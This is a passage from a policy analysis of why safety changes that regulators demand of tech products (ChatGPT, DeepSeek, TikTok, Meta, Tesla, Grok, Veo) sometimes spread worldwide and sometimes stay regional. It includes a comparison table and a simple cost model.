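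| ChatGPT: compulsory age check | Italian order | Account check | No | Lost users, number unpublished | Not measured |
| ChatGPT for Teens | OpenAI, amid American lawsuits and state laws | Stated or predicted age | Yes | Unknown | Tests of answers, not of harm |
| GPT-5.6: approved partners only | White House request | Delayed release | Yes | 13 days' delay | Time for further tests |
| Meta: choice of less personalised adverts | European Commission, after a fine | Compulsory choice screen | No | Perhaps 4% of European advertising revenue | Not measured |
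| Tesla: stronger attention warnings | American regulator, through a recall | Software update | A similar recall in China | Unknown | Crashes continued, rate not compared |
| Tesla: 10% speed margin | European approval process | Regional software | Among approving European countries | Unknown | Not measured |

Five of these sixteen changes reached users worldwide. That proportion isn't an estimate of how often safer defaults spread, because cases are easiest to find when two versions still exist. If a company applies a European rule everywhere from the first day, there is no separate regional version to find. Wood's count has the opposite bias, since a company is more likely to announce a worldwide improvement than to announce that it limited one to Britain.

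### Why most of them stayed regional

Nearly every company in the table could separate its versions cheaply. DeepSeek is the clearest exception, because it trained its refusals into a model that it serves to everyone. This is close to the early fork in development that Siegmann and Anderljung had in mind, although they were thinking of rules for trustworthy AI. A rule that requires changes to a model's training is therefore more likely to spread than one that a company can satisfy with a filter, whether the training makes the model safer or more censored.

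Cost also explains much of why some safer defaults spread and others stay regional. A company keeps a safer default regional if extending it would lose more money than maintaining separate versions would cost. Meta, for example, could lose about $1 billion a quarter by offering its advertising choice in the United States and Canada. OpenAI made two changes to ChatGPT in response to the same Italian order. It offered the history switch, which most people probably ignore, to everyone, but kept the compulsory age check, which could make people give up on ChatGPT, in Italy.

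For products that earn money from attention, a time limit that works reduces viewing and so probably revenue. A limit can therefore spread because it has little effect. TikTok could afford to give teenagers everywhere its 60-minute prompt partly because the prompt reduced viewing by only 1.4% in the company's own test.

Whether a safer version spreads also depends on the type of legal pressure. A company that needs approval before it can sell a feature, as Tesla does in Europe, has a strong reason to comply. But the approval covers a particular version in particular countries, so Tesla gains nothing in Texas from meeting Dutch conditions.

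Fines have a similar limit. The Commission can base a DSA fine on TikTok's worldwide turnover, but TikTok can avoid the fine by changing the app only for Europeans. A larger fine makes TikTok more likely to comply in Europe but gives it no further reason to make the same changes in Brazil.

Commitments are even less likely to spread, because the company drafts them and has an incentive to offer the least that the regulator will accept. For example, TikTok promised to withdraw its rewards programme from the EU, and DeepSeek promised a warning in Italian.

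Lawsuits and publicity can spread a safer version to more places than one regulator's demand can, because a company can't end them by satisfying that regulator. X was under pressure from several governments at once when it restricted photo editing, and so was OpenAI when it released its version for teenagers. Each additional place that demands a safer default also leaves fewer customers for the version without it.

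Suppose a company sells in ten markets of equal size. Adopting a safer default would cost it 1 million a year in each market, and keeping two versions costs 3 million a year. If one market requires the default, extending it to the other nine would cost 9 million, so the company keeps two versions. Once eight markets require it, extending it to the last two costs only 2 million, so a single version is cheaper. But if keeping two versions cost only 20,000 a year, the company would save money by keeping both even after nine markets required the default, and the tenth might have to pass its own law to get it. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026* gives a real example of overlapping rules. California's transparency requirements for AI, in force since January, closely resemble the EU's, and the law firm suggests that companies can build one global compliance programme around both.

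Bradford's conditions leave out the company's home country, which also seems to matter. American pressure preceded OpenAI's worldwide changes for teenagers and the delay of GPT-5.6, and Chinese law shaped DeepSeek's model for users everywhere. Foreign regulators mostly got changes for their own residents, as the EU did from TikTok and Meta and Italy did from DeepSeek. One possible reason is that companies design a product for their home market first and then export it. Another is that a home government can threaten the whole company, while a foreign one can usually threaten only its local sales. There are too few cases to separate these explanations, and ByteDance is an exception because it kept Douyin's lock in China.

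### Cases that don't fit

Low cost is not enough to make a safer version spread. DeepSeek's warning has stayed in Italy, although showing it everywhere would cost almost nothing. Limiting it to Italy also costs almost nothing, so comparing the two costs doesn't predict much. DeepSeek may never have considered showing it elsewhere.

Grok's restrictions are harder to explain by the type of pressure. X faced the same outrage over all of Grok's images of undressed people, yet it blocked editing worldwide and blocked generation only where the images were illegal. Most of the scandal concerned altered photos of real women and children, so X may have applied worldwide only the restriction that would quieten its critics.

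Google applied its adults-only rule worldwide to Veo 3 videos made from a starting image, although no regulator is known to have demanded it. The company may have judged that videos of real children were too risky anywhere. Its rule for videos made from text stayed regional, even though both rules used the same setting.

Lawsuits don't always produce a worldwide change. More than a dozen American states have sued TikTok, yet it still lets teenagers dismiss the 60-minute prompt. This is probably because TikTok would lose more usage from a stricter version than OpenAI does. OpenAI's teenage version of ChatGPT changes what the chatbot will discuss but doesn't limit how long teenagers can use it, whereas a 60-minute limit they couldn't dismiss would have cut average viewing in TikTok's test by at least 45%.

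Advertising to teenagers is the hardest case to explain by cost. Google announced worldwide limits on targeting under-18s in 2021, before the EU had adopted the DSA. In 2023, TikTok stopped personalising adverts for teenagers in response to the DSA, but announced the change only for Europe. Both companies could separate users by country and earned money from advertising. Google may have had less to lose because teenagers were a smaller part of its business, but neither company has published the revenue figures needed to check this.
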